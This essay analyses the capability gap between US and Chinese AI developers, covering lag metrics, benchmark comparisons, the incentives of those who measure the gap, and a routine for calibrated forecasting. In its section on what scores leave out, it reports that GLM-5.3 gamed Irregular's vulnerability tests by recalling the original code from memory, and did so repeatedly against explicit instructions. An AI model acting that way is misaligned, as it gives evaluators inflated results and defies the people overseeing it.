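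OpenAI had made a more precise forecast before it released its first reasoning model, when its staff told senior US officials that they believed they were four to six months ahead of the competition. DeepSeek appeared five months later. Katrina Mulligan, who works on OpenAI's relations with the military and intelligence agencies, told a conference that the surprise was that the first lab to catch up was Chinese, according to The Washington Times (2025).

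OpenAI's estimate of its lead was therefore accurate, and R1 gave staff little reason to change it, but they did need to revise their ranking of competitors. The company head could make the same mistake if she correctly forecasts that someone will match her product within six months but watches only the rivals she already respects.

Some signs that Chinese AI companies were catching up had been public. Ding told Gordon that the gap had visibly started closing in the autumn of 2024, especially among open-weight models, as Chinese companies got better at training small models efficiently. DeepSeek had released V3 before R1. The Wire China's *Chinese AI Companies Are Catching Up Despite U.S. Restrictions*, written during the Biden administration, reported that some people thought Chinese companies could overtake the American leaders. Gordon writes that few long-term observers of China's economy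 were surprised, because Chinese firms had already caught up in solar panels and electric cars.

These signs look stronger in hindsight than they did at the time. Public evidence also suggested that China would fall behind. Its early chatbots were generally worse than ChatGPT even in Chinese, its government had spent years restraining technology companies, and American export rules blocked its access to the best chips. A careful reader of this evidence in December 2024 might have given a Chinese laboratory a 20 or 30% chance of being first to match o1, high enough that R1 would have been unwelcome news but not a shock.

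Many people then revised too far, or revised the wrong beliefs. Technology stocks lost more than $1 trillion in value and recovered part of it within the week. Froman (2025), in *DeepSeek*, collected reactions from his colleagues at the Council on Foreign Relations. He described some people who played R1 down and thought DeepSeek had secretly used banned chips, and others who overrated it and concluded that export controls were a mistake and that no company could keep a lead in AI.

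R1's performance was strong evidence that DeepSeek could match an American model within months, because outsiders could download it and test it. The claim about cost was weaker, since it came from DeepSeek and covered only one training run. The evidence about export controls was weaker still, because DeepSeek might have obtained restricted chips, or might have done even better with more of them. An investor who took R1 as proof of all these things revised several beliefs when the evidence fully supported revising only the one about performance.

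Commentators called R1 a "Sputnik moment", and the real Sputnik had also led to an overreaction, the missile gap.

The surprise happened again in July 2026, when Kimi K3, a model from the Chinese company Moonshot, unsettled financial markets. DW's *US-China AI rivalry heats up as Chinese models gain ground* (2026) describes China as going from as much as five years behind to a few months behind. The Washington Post's *As China advances in AI, Trump faces a new test* notes that the top American companies had appeared comfortably ahead for months. A second surprise of the same kind suggests that some people had learned too little from the first. But American companies had released much stronger models in the meantime, so the gap may really have widened and then narrowed. Only measuring the gap over time could distinguish between these explanations.

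### A dispute over what had failed

In mid-2025 a member of an online forum whose users try to reason by Bayes' rule posted a list of other members' old claims about China and AI. They included claims that China had neither the resources nor the desire to compete with the United States to build artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI that can do most of what people can, and that non-Western countries posed no appreciable risk. He argued that the claims had been confidently wrong in the same direction and that almost nobody had admitted it.

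Several people replied that the claims were about whether China intended to race. A journalist on the list said he had only criticized a report to Congress for offering no evidence that China was racing towards AGI, and had never said it wasn't. Another member said nearly everyone had expected China to follow quickly once others had shown the way. A third asked for evidence that Chinese companies wanted to build AGI, not just to make useful products and keep up with the West. The critic answered that these companies' models were as good as OpenAI's and Anthropic's.

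His answer doesn't distinguish the two possibilities, because a company that only wanted to keep up would also build good models. Suppose someone gave a 20% chance that China was racing to AGI, and thought R1 had a 60% chance of appearing if it was and a 50% chance if it wasn't. Seeing R1 should raise her estimate only from 20% to 23%. The same event can change a belief about a rival's ability much more than a belief about its intentions. If she also gave a 20% chance that Chinese laboratories could match American ones within months, and thought R1 was ten times as likely to appear if they could, that estimate should rise to 71%.

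Kyle Chan discussed China's goals separately from its abilities in written testimony to the US House committee on competition with China. He wrote that Chinese policymakers were not aiming for AGI, and that China's best models lagged American ones by several months or more.

Some claims on the list remain doubtful even with this distinction. A claim that China lacked the resources to compete was about ability, and R1 is evidence against it. The member who recalled that everyone had expected fast following may have been right, but without a written forecast he could also have been showing hindsight bias. The person who made the remark about non-Western countries replied that it had been accurate two years earlier and that the world had since changed. Nobody could check this, because he had given no date by which the remark might stop being true and had not defined an appreciable risk.

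The critic's method was also flawed. He chose most of his examples after he knew how things had turned out, so it was not a fair test in Dawid's sense. It would have been fairer to collect every forecast about China that the forum's members had made before a certain date, but few of those forecasts included probabilities, so they would still have been hard to score.

The table sorts the kinds of claim that the two sides were arguing about.

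| Claim | Evidence that would settle it | Status after R1 |
|---|---|---|
| Chinese laboratories can't match a leading US model within a year | Both models' results on the same tests | False |
| China is not racing to build AGI | An agreed sign, such as the state taking over large amounts of computing power | Almost unchanged |
| China will not be first to build AGI | An agreed definition of AGI, and the outcome | Open |
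| No appreciable risk comes from non-Western countries | None, until someone defines the risk and sets a date | Impossible to grade |

The critic did ask the journalist a useful question when he asked what future event would change his mind. The journalist suggested that governments would be racing if they concentrated large amounts of computing power in projects they owned or had hired companies to run, as China does in *AI 2027*. The critic objected that China had caught up whether or not it met anyone's definition of racing, but the journalist had named a sign that people could check for. Lifland and colleagues, who had predicted it themselves, checked in their August 2026 update and wrote that they would probably have heard if China had consolidated its AI projects in this way. By that test, the claim that China wasn't racing had held up for another year.

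Claims that a rival is strong can be just as hard to grade. The Washington Times reported that after DeepSeek's success, Michael Kuiken, a member of a commission that advises Congress on China, said he assumed that China's best AI was still "behind the curtain". He may be right, but a strong public model would seem to confirm his claim and a weak one wouldn't count against it. He could make the claim testable by giving a probability that a Chinese company will release a model within six months that beats every American model on a named test. If he gave 40% and no such model appeared, he would have to explain why China had not released the better models he assumed it had, and lower his estimate unless his forecast had included secrecy from the start.

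## Measuring how far one AI developer is behind another

"Eight months behind" can refer to a rival's lag or its forward gap. The lag is how long ago the first developer reached the rival's current level. The forward gap is how long the rival will need to reach today's frontier, the best performance any developer has achieved. Testers can measure the lag because it lies in the past, but they can only forecast the forward gap. A developer needs that forecast to judge how long it could stop work before the rival caught up.

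### Lag and forward gap

Epoch AI combines the results of many benchmarks (standard sets of test tasks) into one number, the Epoch Capabilities Index. OpenAI's GPT-5, released on 7 August 2025, scores 150.0 on it, and GPT-5.5, released on 23 April 2026, scores 158.2. If a rival's best model scored 150.0 on the day GPT-5.5 was released, the rival's lag, the time since OpenAI reached that score, would be about eight and a half months. Its forward gap, the time it would need to reach GPT-5.5's score, would depend on how quickly it could gain another 8.2 points.

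| Rival's gain per year | Forward gap |
|---|---|
| 15 points | 6.6 months |
| 11.6 points | 8.5 months |
| 8 points | 12.3 months |

The middle row is the pace at which the frontier went from 150.0 to 158.2. The lag and the forward gap are equal only if the rival improves at that pace. The choice of leading model also matters a little. GPT-5.5 Pro, a version released the same day, scores 159.4, and a rival gaining 15 points a year would need 7.5 months to reach that.

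A jump at the frontier immediately widens the forward gap but doesn't change the lag. If a leader had released a model scoring 166 the next day, the rival's lag would still have been eight and a half months, but at 15 points a year the rival would have needed almost 13 months to catch up.

A small change in score can also change the lag a lot. Kimi K2.6, an open-weight model that Moonshot released in April 2026, scores 151.6. The frontier passed that level in November 2025, when Google released Gemini 3 Pro at 153.5, so Kimi's lag was about five months. The imaginary rival scored only 1.6 points lower, but its lag was three and a half months longer because the frontier had hardly risen between August and November.

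A rival's lag also depends on when it is measured, because it grows by a day every day until the rival releases a better model. If the rival releases a model every four months, and each one matches the frontier of four months earlier, its lag grows from four months on release day to eight just before the next release, and averages six. A newspaper that reports the lag only on release days will make the rival look two months closer than it is on average.

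### One model, six estimates

Published estimates disagree partly because they cover different models. Estimates for GLM-5.2, an open-weight model that the Chinese company Z.ai released on 16 June 2026, are easier to compare because several groups tested it. The US government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) evaluated it in *Assessment of Z.ai's GLM-5.2* (2026). Britain's AI Security Institute (AISI) tested its hacking skills for *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* In *How far behind is open-source AI?*, the programmer yaroslavvb (2026) calculated its lag on an index published by the company Artificial Analysis.

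| Source | Test | Comparable model | Lag at release |
|---|---|---|---|
| Z.ai | Coding | Between Claude Opus 4.7 and 4.8 | Under 2 months |
| yaroslavvb | Artificial Analysis index | GPT-5.4 | 3.4 months |
| AISI | Short cyber tasks | Claude Opus 4.6 | 4 months |
| CAISI | Cyber benchmarks | Claude Opus 4.6 | 4 months |
| CAISI | Cyber, software, science and maths | GPT-5.2 | 6 months |
| AISI | Long simulated attacks | Claude Opus 4.5 | Almost 7 months |

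Z.ai's own estimate is the most favorable to the company. CAISI responded with results from PortBench, a private software test it built. Z.ai's GLM-5.2 scored 42% and Opus 4.8 scored 61%.

AISI got different lags from its short and long tests. The short tests cover single skills, such as finding a flaw in a program. One long test is a 32-step attack on a simulated company network, which AISI thinks would take a human expert about 20 hours. Small differences between models compound over that many steps. If one model completes each step 95% of the time and another 90%, they look similar on single steps, but their chances of completing all 32 are 19% and 3%. AISI still gives its long tests less weight, because it has few of them and can't tell whether a model that stalls lacks a hacking skill or the ability to stick to a plan.

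AISI's headline estimate of a 4 to 7 month lag fits GLM-5.2 better than DeepSeek V4 Pro, the other model in the study. V4 Pro matched a model five months older on the short tasks. On the long attack, it did worse than Claude Sonnet 4.5, which was seven months older and had not been at the cyber frontier even at release. V4 Pro's lag on that test was therefore more than seven months.

The measured lag can also depend on what the testers hold equal. AISI gave every model the same allowance of tokens, the units of text that models read and write. A full run of the long attack cost about $85 with Opus 4.5 and $1.19 with V4 Pro, so $85 would buy about 70 attempts with the cheaper model. If one success is enough, the lag at equal spending could be much shorter than the lag at equal tokens.

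### How CAISI got eight months and Epoch got four

In the spring of 2026, two careful groups published estimates of the lag behind the frontier that differed by a factor of two. CAISI (2026) tested DeepSeek V4 Pro in April and put it about eight months behind, level with GPT-5. A month later, Epoch AI reported that the best open-weight models had trailed by an average of four months since January.

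CAISI used nine benchmarks in five subjects and combined them with a method from educational testing, where examiners estimate how able each student is and how hard each question is at the same time. It treats models as students and tasks as questions:

probability of solving a task = 1 / (1 + e^−(ability − difficulty))

It then rescales ability so that a lead of 400 points multiplies the odds of solving a task by ten. V4 Pro scored 800, Opus 4.6 scored 999 and GPT-5.5 scored 1,260. If V4 Pro has a 50% chance of solving a task, Opus 4.6 should solve it 76% of the time and GPT-5.5 93%. On an easier task that V4 Pro solves 95% of the time, GPT-5.5 should succeed 99.6% of the time, so on an easy test the same difference in ability would appear as a gap of less than five percentage points.

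| Benchmark | DeepSeek V4 Pro | Claude Opus 4.6 | GPT-5.5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| PortBench (software, private) | 44% | 60% | 78% |
| ARC-AGI-2 (abstract puzzles, semi-private) | 46% | 63% | 79% |
| CTF-Archive-Diamond (hacking problems) | 32% | 46% | 71% |
| SWE-Bench Verified (software, public) | 74% | 79% | 81% |
| GPQA-Diamond (science questions) | 90% | 91% | 96% |
| OTIS-AIME (competition maths) | 97% | 92% | 100% |

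DeepSeek's V4 Pro beat Opus 4.6 on all three of CAISI's maths tests but lost badly on the puzzles, the hacking problems and PortBench. A single ability score can't show that a model is ahead in one subject and behind in another, so the eight-month gap depends on CAISI's decision to weight the five subjects equally. Moonshot's Kimi K2 Thinking had similarly uneven results when CAISI tested it in late 2025. It beat GPT-5 by 93% to 92% on one maths test but scored 40% to GPT-5's 74% on a set of hacking problems.

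DeepSeek's own report, which used other benchmarks, made V4 Pro look roughly equal to models that were two months old. CAISI committed to its tests before seeing any results, which is a good reason to trust its choice over DeepSeek's. It also reproduced DeepSeek's published score on GPQA-Diamond, so a badly configured copy of the model probably doesn't explain the difference.

Epoch AI's lower figure comes largely from how it handles uncertainty. For each day from 1 January to 28 May, Epoch took the best open-weight model and looked for the last date on which the frontier was not significantly better. To test significance, it recalculated every model's score many times from random resamples of the benchmark results. If the open-weight model beat an older leader in at least 5% of these recalculations, Epoch counted it as having caught up. This rule favors the follower. When Epoch instead required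 the follower's best estimate to be higher than the leader's, the average lag rose from four months to six.

The remaining two months of disagreement between Epoch and CAISI are more likely to come from private tests than from which models each compares. Epoch warns that open-weight models tend to do worse on private tests, perhaps because their developers work harder at raising public scores, and that its figure may therefore be too low. Epoch compares open-weight models with closed ones, while CAISI compares Chinese models with American ones, but this difference hardly matters because the best open-weight models in those months were Chinese.

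Epoch also measured the vertical distance in scores, which averaged 8 points, with a 90% range of 7 to 11. A rival gaining 15 points a year would need about 6.4 months to cover it. That is a better estimate of how long a lead would last than the headline figure of four months, provided 15 points a year is realistic for that rival.

### Leaderboards and percentages

Public leaderboards often show a smaller gap. Moonshot's Kimi K3, whose release unsettled markets in July 2026, beat Anthropic's and OpenAI's best models on front-end coding in a ranking by the evaluation company Arena. Axios' *China just erased America's AI lead* (2026) noted that American AI leaders and policymakers had until then taken comfort in estimates of a 6-to-12-month gap. Kimi K3 ranked third in the world on the Artificial Analysis index in July. By mid-September it had fallen to ninth because American companies had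 released stronger models, according to The Korea Times' *As world debates risks of AI, China closes technology gap with US* (2026).

A week after the release, the British and American institutes published a *Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026). On average, Kimi K3 reached step 17 of the 32-step attack, GLM-5.2 reached step 11, and the strongest American models reached step 28.5. Kimi K3 never got as far as running arbitrary code on any of 41 flaws in the software that runs Chrome's web pages, while the strongest models did so on an average of 20. The institutes gave Kimi K3's overall cyber score a wide margin of error because they calculated it from that one benchmark. Even so, the gap was larger than the leaderboards alone suggested.

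The claim that DeepSeek was 3% behind its US rivals spread widely in October 2026. Mint's *DeepSeek narrows AI gap with US rivals to just 3%* reports that Bloomberg Intelligence, a research firm for investors, had compared scores on the LiveBench leaderboard, where DeepSeek V4.1 Flash had 81.1 and Anthropic's model 83.4. The gap had been 15% early in the year and 9% in May. But the Chinese model was only sixth, and a percentage gap in scores doesn't measure how far behind a developer is in time. The gap also depends on the test. Tom's Hardware's *Beijing's AI ambitions are under threat as models may fall behind* reports that on the Artificial Analysis index in late November, the best Chinese model had 47 points and the best American one 65, a gap of 28%. Newer American models explain part of the difference from October. The index had also recently added tests on which Chinese models do worse.

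### Estimates since September 2026

The most recent estimates are mostly longer than Epoch's four months, but they measure different things.

| Published | Test | Result |
|---|---|---|
| September | Mozilla's estimate for open-weight models | 3 to 6 months |
| 23 September | Epoch, photographs of furniture assembly | 7 months |
| October | Anthropic, attacks on Chrome's engine | 50 successes in 410 for GLM-5.3, 56 for Mythos Preview |
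| 16 October | Epoch, cyber index | 6 to 7 months |
| 27 November | Tom's Hardware, forecast for Chinese models | Up to 9 months |

Epoch AI's *Open-weight models* lists a gap of three months in October 2025 and four in May 2026, then seven months and 6–7 months. The first two figures are for general ability and the last two each cover a single subject, so they don't show that the gap has doubled. AISI's July figures had shown the cyber gap narrowing, from 6–10 months through most of 2025 to 4–7 months. Only a series that keeps the same test and the same rule can show a trend. CAISI's comes closest for cyber. As The Decoder describes it, the Chinese and American lines both rise, and the Chinese line stays below.

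Anthropic's result suggests a shorter lag. Kumari (2026), in *Anthropic's GLM-5.3 concerns put US-China, open AI debate back in focus*, reports that Z.ai's GLM-5.3, released in August, did almost as well as Mythos Preview, which AISI had tested in April. GLM-5.3 had 50 successes and Mythos Preview had 56, a difference that could easily be chance. But this was only one benchmark, and the scores can't be compared with other testers' results. CAISI, which counts partial progress on the same benchmark, gave Mythos Preview 57%, while its 56 full successes in 410 attempts here come to 14%.

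The nine-month gap in Tom's Hardware is a forecast of what may happen if Chinese companies lose access to rented chips and to American models they can learn from. Nobody has measured such a gap yet. The same article gives Epoch's 6 to 7 months as the distance between GLM-5.3 and Claude Opus 5.5, a much newer model. But Barry reported in *Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber* that GLM-5.3 matched the frontier of 6 to 7 months earlier. GLM-5.3's successors could take more or less time than that lag to match Opus 5.5.

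### What the scores leave out

Test scores can overstate or understate what a developer can do. DeepSeek's R1 matched OpenAI's o1 on several tests in January 2025, yet Cloutier, Kan and colleagues (2026), in *Are Open Models Catching Up?*, claim that nobody used R1 for economically valuable work. They think GLM-5.3 and Kimi K3 can do many of the coding jobs that customers pay Anthropic for. If they are right, the gap in usefulness closed later than the gap in scores.

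Unreleased models are the most obvious omission from public comparisons. Epoch notes that leading companies don't always publish their best systems, so the real gap may be larger than the public one. The rival may be holding models back too, so the real gap differs from the public one only by the difference between the two companies' release delays. If the public lag is steady at six months, and the leader holds each model for four months before release while the rival holds each for one, the lag between their best internal models is nine months. It would be six months if both held their models for four.

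Models may also have seen the test questions, or their answers, in training. The security firm Irregular planted flaws in open-source code and asked GLM-5.3 to find them. In about 80% of the successful runs it examined, the model had reconstructed the original code from memory, which helped it see what had changed, according to Help Net Security's *Open-weight AI model GLM-5.3 cheated its way to correct answers* (2026). In separate tests, the model repeatedly did this even though Irregular had forbidden it. Cutting off internet access doesn't prevent it, because the code is already in the model. But Irregular had seen closed models do the same thing, and memory distorts a comparison only to the extent that one side relies on it more.

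Fresh tests should reduce the problem. They widened the gap in CAISI's results, but they don't always. In November the Israeli company A Security built new web applications, each set containing 14 planted flaws that no model could have seen before. Infosecurity Magazine's *Chinese AI Models Top Vulnerability Discovery New Test* reports that DeepSeek V4.1 Flash found 93% of the flaws per run (13 of 14) and GLM-5.3 found 86% (12 of 14), matching or beating five models from Google, xAI and OpenAI. The company tested no Anthropic model, and it ran every model inside its own four-part attack system, which may have made up for some of their weaknesses. The results are still evidence that Chinese models don't owe their scores only to familiar questions.

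A rival may also have learned from the leader's answers through distillation, in which engineers put many questions to a stronger model and train their own on its replies. On 8 September three American security agencies said that Chinese developers had done this aggressively to American models, but several of the Chinese laboratories deny that their progress came from it. The Decoder suggests that distillation may explain why Kimi K3 is so much weaker at cyberattacks than its general ranking implies. This is unproven but plausible, because American companies block many of the requests whose answers would teach a model to attack. To the extent that a rival relies on distillation, its lag partly reflects how freely the leader lets others use its model. If the leader hid more of its models' reasoning, the lag could grow even if the rival's staff and methods stayed the same.

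Computing power limits what a developer can do next. Epoch estimates that GPT-5 took about 11 times as much computation to train as Moonshot's Kimi K2.5, though it marks the GPT-5 figure as speculative. Kimi K2.5 came out almost six months later and scored less than two points lower. Moonshot may be very efficient, or it may take less computation to reach a level that someone else has already reached. Scores also measure only one copy of a model. A company with more chips can run more copies and try more experiments, which affects how fast it progresses and therefore the forward gap.

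Observers disagree about whether the chip shortage is holding Chinese AI companies back. In October, Robert Lea of Bloomberg Intelligence thought they were finding ways around it. By late November, Tom's Hardware cited reports that Z.ai had postponed releases because the United States had made it harder to rent advanced chips elsewhere in Asia. A few delayed releases could reflect a temporary shortage, so they justify a modest revision to the forecast until the next models appear.

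Judging a company by its models can overrate or underrate its staff. The American press later reported that, before R1, many researchers believed China lacked the talent to keep up. The Hoover Institution (2026) tested that belief by tracing the careers of the 356 people who wrote DeepSeek's seven main papers. It found career histories for 271 of them, and 145 of those (53.5%) had never worked or studied outside Chinese institutions. Depending on the other 85, the true share could be anywhere from 41% to 65%. A core team of 31 people had worked on all seven papers, and ten of them had only ever been at Chinese institutions. A company that had only copied an American model once would not need such a stable team.

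The Hoover study also found that the median citation count of DeepSeek's authors rose from 249 to 681 in a year, but part of the rise came from the success of DeepSeek's own papers, so it can't serve as independent evidence that the papers would succeed. Of the authors who had moved between countries, 70% ended up in China. This is compatible with a figure Qian cites in *Why the US May Never Feel Comfortable Pacing*, that 87 of 100 researchers of Chinese origin who worked at American institutions in 2019 were still at one in 2025. The Hoover study started from people who had written papers for a Chinese company, so it was bound to find many who had gone home. It shows that DeepSeek has strong researchers, but Qian's figure is the better guide to whether the United States is losing its own.

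Staff numbers matter too. Qian reports that DeepSeek had about a twentieth of Anthropic's headcount at the end of 2025, and that Chinese labs pay roughly an eighth as much as American ones.

### Following and leading

A company that can match the frontier within six months can't necessarily advance it. It knows from the leader's release that the goal is possible, and it may be able to learn from the leader's published methods and model outputs. A short lag is therefore strong evidence that a company can follow but weak evidence that it can lead. Suppose an analyst thinks there is a 15% chance that a Chinese laboratory could lead if it had to. She gives it a 90% chance of matching the frontier within six months if it could lead, and a 70% chance if it could only follow. If the laboratory does match the frontier in that time, she should raise her 15% to about 18%.

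State of AI's *Could China Take The Frontier AI Lead?* proposes a better test, which is whether a Chinese model takes first place on a major general leaderboard and keeps it through routine updates. No Chinese model had held first place on Arena's overall ranking when the page was last updated, and Kimi K3's win in front-end coding would be too narrow to count. The test measures what a laboratory can do now, but it is a much weaker guide to what the laboratory would do with more computing power, since it might have the people and ideas to lead but lack the chips.

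The distinction matters most when a leader considers slowing down. In the earlier example, the rival is at 150 and the frontier is at 158.2. If the leader stops for eight and a half months because that is the rival's lag, and the rival gains 15 points a year on its own, the rival will catch up after 6.6 months and be at 160.6 when the pause ends. But if the rival moves that fast only because it has someone to follow, and would gain 8 points a year alone, it will reach only 155.7 by then. No published lag can show which of these would happen, because all of them were measured while the leaders kept moving.

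### What the measurers gain

Anthropic has a direct reason to care about the size of its lead. In February 2026, it rewrote its Responsible Scaling Policy and dropped an earlier promise to pause development whenever its safeguards were inadequate. Under the new policy, it would not pause if it lacked a significant lead over a competitor. In a September essay that Qian quotes, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, similarly argued that democracies can slow AI development only by as much as American companies lead those of authoritarian states, chiefly China.

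A small estimated lead frees Anthropic from an expensive pause and strengthens Amodei's case for keeping advanced chips from China. A large one helps it sell Claude and reassure investors. People inside the same company can want different estimates, and so can supporters and opponents of a pause. When Anthropic published the tests that put GLM-5.3 close to its own Mythos Preview, it supported its argument that powerful open-weight models are dangerous, but it also told customers that a model they could download was nearly as good at one task. Anthropic's interests alone therefore don't show whether it is more likely to overestimate or underestimate its lead.

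Z.ai and DeepSeek have a simpler motive, which is that both want customers to think they have caught up. Their own figures for the gap are the shortest in every comparison above. The state-owned China Daily's *China narrowing AI gap with US* (2026) repeated the 3% figure as the lowest on record. Bloomberg Intelligence had added that rankings change quickly and that only three of the 15 models listed were Chinese.

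CAISI is part of the US Department of Commerce. The US government restricts chip exports to China and can present a large gap as proof that the restrictions work. CAISI's headline for an earlier evaluation referred to DeepSeek's "Shortcomings and Risks", and it said then that DeepSeek's models trailed American ones in cost as well as performance. But its 2026 evaluation reported that V4 Pro was cheaper than a comparable American model on five of seven benchmarks, which a body that only wanted to make DeepSeek look bad would be unlikely to publish. CAISI's advance commitment to a set of tests is a better protection against bias, though CAISI still chose which tests to commit to.

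AISI studies the gap to learn how long defenders have to prepare before anyone can download a model with today's most dangerous abilities. A short gap makes that work more urgent and gives the institute a stronger claim on ministers' attention. AISI says its tests probably underrate open-weight models slightly, which would make the true gap shorter than it reported.

Fear can lead people to overrate a rival, just as wishful thinking can lead them to underrate one, and the same checks apply to both. Qian argues that many Americans, still shaken by DeepSeek's success in January 2025, seize on any sign of Chinese strength and discount benchmarks that show China months behind. For example, people cite China's electricity supply, about twice as large as America's, as a decisive advantage even though China is short of the advanced chips needed to use that power for computation. Qian may be biased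 too, since a large gap would support Qian's argument against using China as a reason not to slow down.

Qian asked people in Washington who wanted a bigger lead before any slowdown how big it would have to be, and nobody had a clear answer. Anthropic's policy doesn't put a number on "significant" either, so six months can be too little this year and nine months too little next year. If the company named a test, a rival and a forward gap in months, outsiders could check whether the condition had been met, and would notice if the estimate changed whenever a pause came near.

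## A routine for keeping estimates of AI developers calibrated

An estimate of an AI company's lead can be checked only if someone writes it down in a form that events could prove wrong. The routine below has six steps. Researchers have tested some of them on forecasts, while others are only plausible. The costs are rough guesses for one claim about one developer.

| Step | Tested on forecasts? | Cost | Sign that it is failing |
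|---|---|---|---|
| 1. Write a gradable claim and state the revisions in advance | No | An hour | People who agree on the facts disagree on whether the claim came true |
| 2. Start from past catch-up times | Partly, as one element of a training course | Half a day, then minutes | The list includes only rivals that caught up |
| 3. Argue the rival's case | Only on quiz answers and on decisions in conflicts | Twenty minutes alone, an afternoon in groups | Every forecast rises by the same amount |
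| 4. Take the median of independent estimates from people with different stakes | Yes for the median, no for the mix of stakes | Ten minutes per person | Estimates bunch around whatever the boss said |
| 5. Revise on a schedule and on named triggers | No | Fifteen minutes a month | Forecasts reverse within weeks |
| 6. Have someone else grade the result and record the cause of each miss | No | An hour a quarter | Every miss is put down to bad luck |

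### A gradable claim and a starting probability

Suppose an analyst at an AI company follows a fictional rival called Heron. Nobody can grade the claim that Heron is catching up, so she could instead predict that between 1 January and 31 March, Heron will release a model that scores at least 62% on a private software test run by a government institute. If 62% was the best score any developer had reached by the end of September, her forecast roughly means that Heron will be at most six months behind the leader on that test. She also has to decide what counts as a release and how to grade the forecast if the institute hasn't tested the model by the deadline.

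Beside the probability, she writes the forecast she will make next quarter if the claim comes true and the one she will make if it doesn't. Writing these figures down lets someone else see when she hasn't followed them, but it doesn't ensure that she will. Tetlock's experts had committed themselves in much the same way, and they still made only part of the change their own figures required.

No experiment seems to compare forecasters who state their revisions in advance with forecasters who don't. *AI forecasting in 2026*, a synthesis of eleven analyses by the forecasting platform Metaculus, reports a loosely related result. In two rounds of tests, AI forecasting bots did worse with prompts that had "Bayesian" in their titles than with other prompts, though the samples were small. This may be because a bot told to use Bayes' rule has to make up the likelihoods and may do so badly.

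To set the starting probability, the analyst lists how long followers took to match earlier frontier scores. Suppose they took 4, 5, 6 and 7 months to match four of those scores, and nobody has matched a fifth after eight months. Followers matched three of the five within six months, which gives a starting probability of 60%. If she left out the fifth because it has no catch-up time yet, she would get 75%. She should leave out only the scores that the frontier reached less than six months ago, including any that followers have already matched.

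The hour of training that made tournament forecasters more accurate taught them, among other things, to start from base rates. Metaculus surveyed 39 people who had built bots for its autumn 2025 contest. Of the top fifteen prize winners, 40% said they calculated base rates rigorously, compared with 7% of the bottom half. About a third of the winners had their bots look up similar questions that had been settled, and none of the non-winners did. These are only correlations, and careful builders probably do many other things well.

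Base rates may work badly for forecasting AI. Astral Codex Ten's *The AI Forecasting Agenda*, written after conversations with staff at the Forecasting Research Institute, notes that top human and AI forecasters have underestimated AI progress every year. One explanation is that they make only slight adjustments to historical trends, which works in most fields but misses a trend as steep as this one. Another is that all AI results are correlated, so several years of misses amount to one large miss.

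This problem should affect catch-up times less than forecasts of scores. If the leader and its followers speed up together, a forecast of next year's best score will be far too low, but the time between them may hardly change. The list can still mislead if conditions change, because times from years when leaders published their methods will be too short for years when they keep them secret.

### Arguing the rival's case

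The analyst next looks for reasons her number might be wrong. In 1984 the psychologists Charles Lord, Mark Lepper and Elizabeth Preston showed supporters and opponents of the death penalty two studies, one suggesting that it deters murder and one suggesting that it doesn't. People normally found the study that agreed with them more convincing. When the researchers told them to be as objective and unbiased as possible, it made no difference. The bias disappeared when they told people to ask, at each step, whether they would have judged the study the same way if it had produced the opposite result.

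An earlier experiment is closer to forecasting because it measured calibration. In 1980 Asher Koriat, Sarah Lichtenstein and Baruch Fischhoff asked people to choose between two answers to general-knowledge questions and say how sure they were. People who first wrote down a reason why their answer might be wrong were better calibrated. Writing down a reason for their answer did not help, presumably because they had already thought of one.

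The analyst can use both instructions. When a test puts Heron far behind, she asks whether she would have trusted the same test if it had put Heron ahead. Before she enters her forecast, she writes down the best reason to think it is too low. If she is more inclined to fear Heron than to dismiss it, she should instead write down the best reason to think the forecast is too high, because the technique works by opposing what a person already believes. Neither experiment involved rivals or future events, so the benefit here is plausible but unproven. She can use the swap check to see whether writing down the reason narrows the difference between her estimates for the two firms.

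Role-playing goes further, but it matters a great deal whether people act out the roles together or think them through alone. Kesten Green and Scott Armstrong (2011) gave people descriptions of nine real conflicts and asked what the parties had decided. Guessing at random would have been right 28% of the time. Students told to think through each party's role on their own were right 33% of the time, and more experienced people at a naval postgraduate school 31%. When groups of students acted out the conflicts, their decisions matched the real ones 60% of the time. The difference is large, though the study covered only nine conflicts and both researchers advocated role-playing.

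Imagining oneself as Heron's chief executive is therefore probably of little use. A useful exercise would need several colleagues to play Heron's managers, its investors and the company it is chasing, and to negotiate with and respond to one another. Even then, the experiment supports role-playing only for predicting decisions. Role-playing could help the analyst forecast whether Heron will release a model early, hold it back or give its chips to paying customers instead of researchers, but not whether Heron's engineers can build the model.

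AI systems don't yet seem to be a good substitute for these colleagues. Astral Codex Ten asked the institute's experts about telling an AI forecaster to pretend to agree with people who expect very fast progress. They said the AI just gives higher numbers on every question about AI, without working out what the view implies. Metaculus likewise found little or no improvement from averaging forecasts by bots with different personalities, though it tried this in only one informal bot and one small unpublished experiment.

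### Combining estimates

Combining several people's forecasts has the best evidence of any step. The Forecasting Research Institute reports that the median forecast in the 2022 tournament was more accurate than individual participants' forecasts by about one standard deviation. A median removes errors that differ from person to person but not errors that everybody shares, so the tournament's medians were still far too low on AI.

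This is the reason for including people with different stakes, though nobody seems to have tested whether it helps. The combined estimate depends on how many people come from each group. Suppose three of the analyst's colleagues give Heron's claim 10%, 12% and 15%, a customer gives it 30% and an investor in Heron gives it 35%. The median of the five is 15%, the highest estimate among her colleagues. If she first takes the median of each group, she gets 12%, 30% and 35%, whose median is 30%. The second method stops her colleagues from outvoting everyone else, but it gives one customer as much weight as three people who may know more, so she should choose the method before she sees the numbers.

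A few good forecasters can do better than a large group. *FutureEval Summer 2026 Results* (Wilson, 2026) compared teams of bots with a team of ten professional forecasters, on a scale where zero means the two sides did equally well. The team of the ten best bots scored −0.26, and the team of all 274 bots scored −12.08. A firm should therefore prefer a few people with good records to a survey of the whole office. It has to judge those records on earlier questions, because anyone can pick a good team after seeing the answers.

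People should write down their estimates before discussing them, since the first person to speak may influence everyone else. They should still have the discussion, because teams consistently did better than individuals in the tournament that produced the superforecasters, according to Good Judgment. If everyone makes a second estimate afterward and the analyst keeps both, she will eventually be able to see whether the discussion improved the forecasts or only made them more alike.

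### Revising and grading

The analyst revises her forecast once a month, and also within a few days of events she has listed in advance. Her list might include an independent test of a new Heron model, a large jump by the leader and a change in Heron's access to chips. She can leave headlines, share prices and Heron's own announcements for the monthly review. Forecasters who revised often were more accurate in the geopolitical tournament, but they weren't given a schedule.

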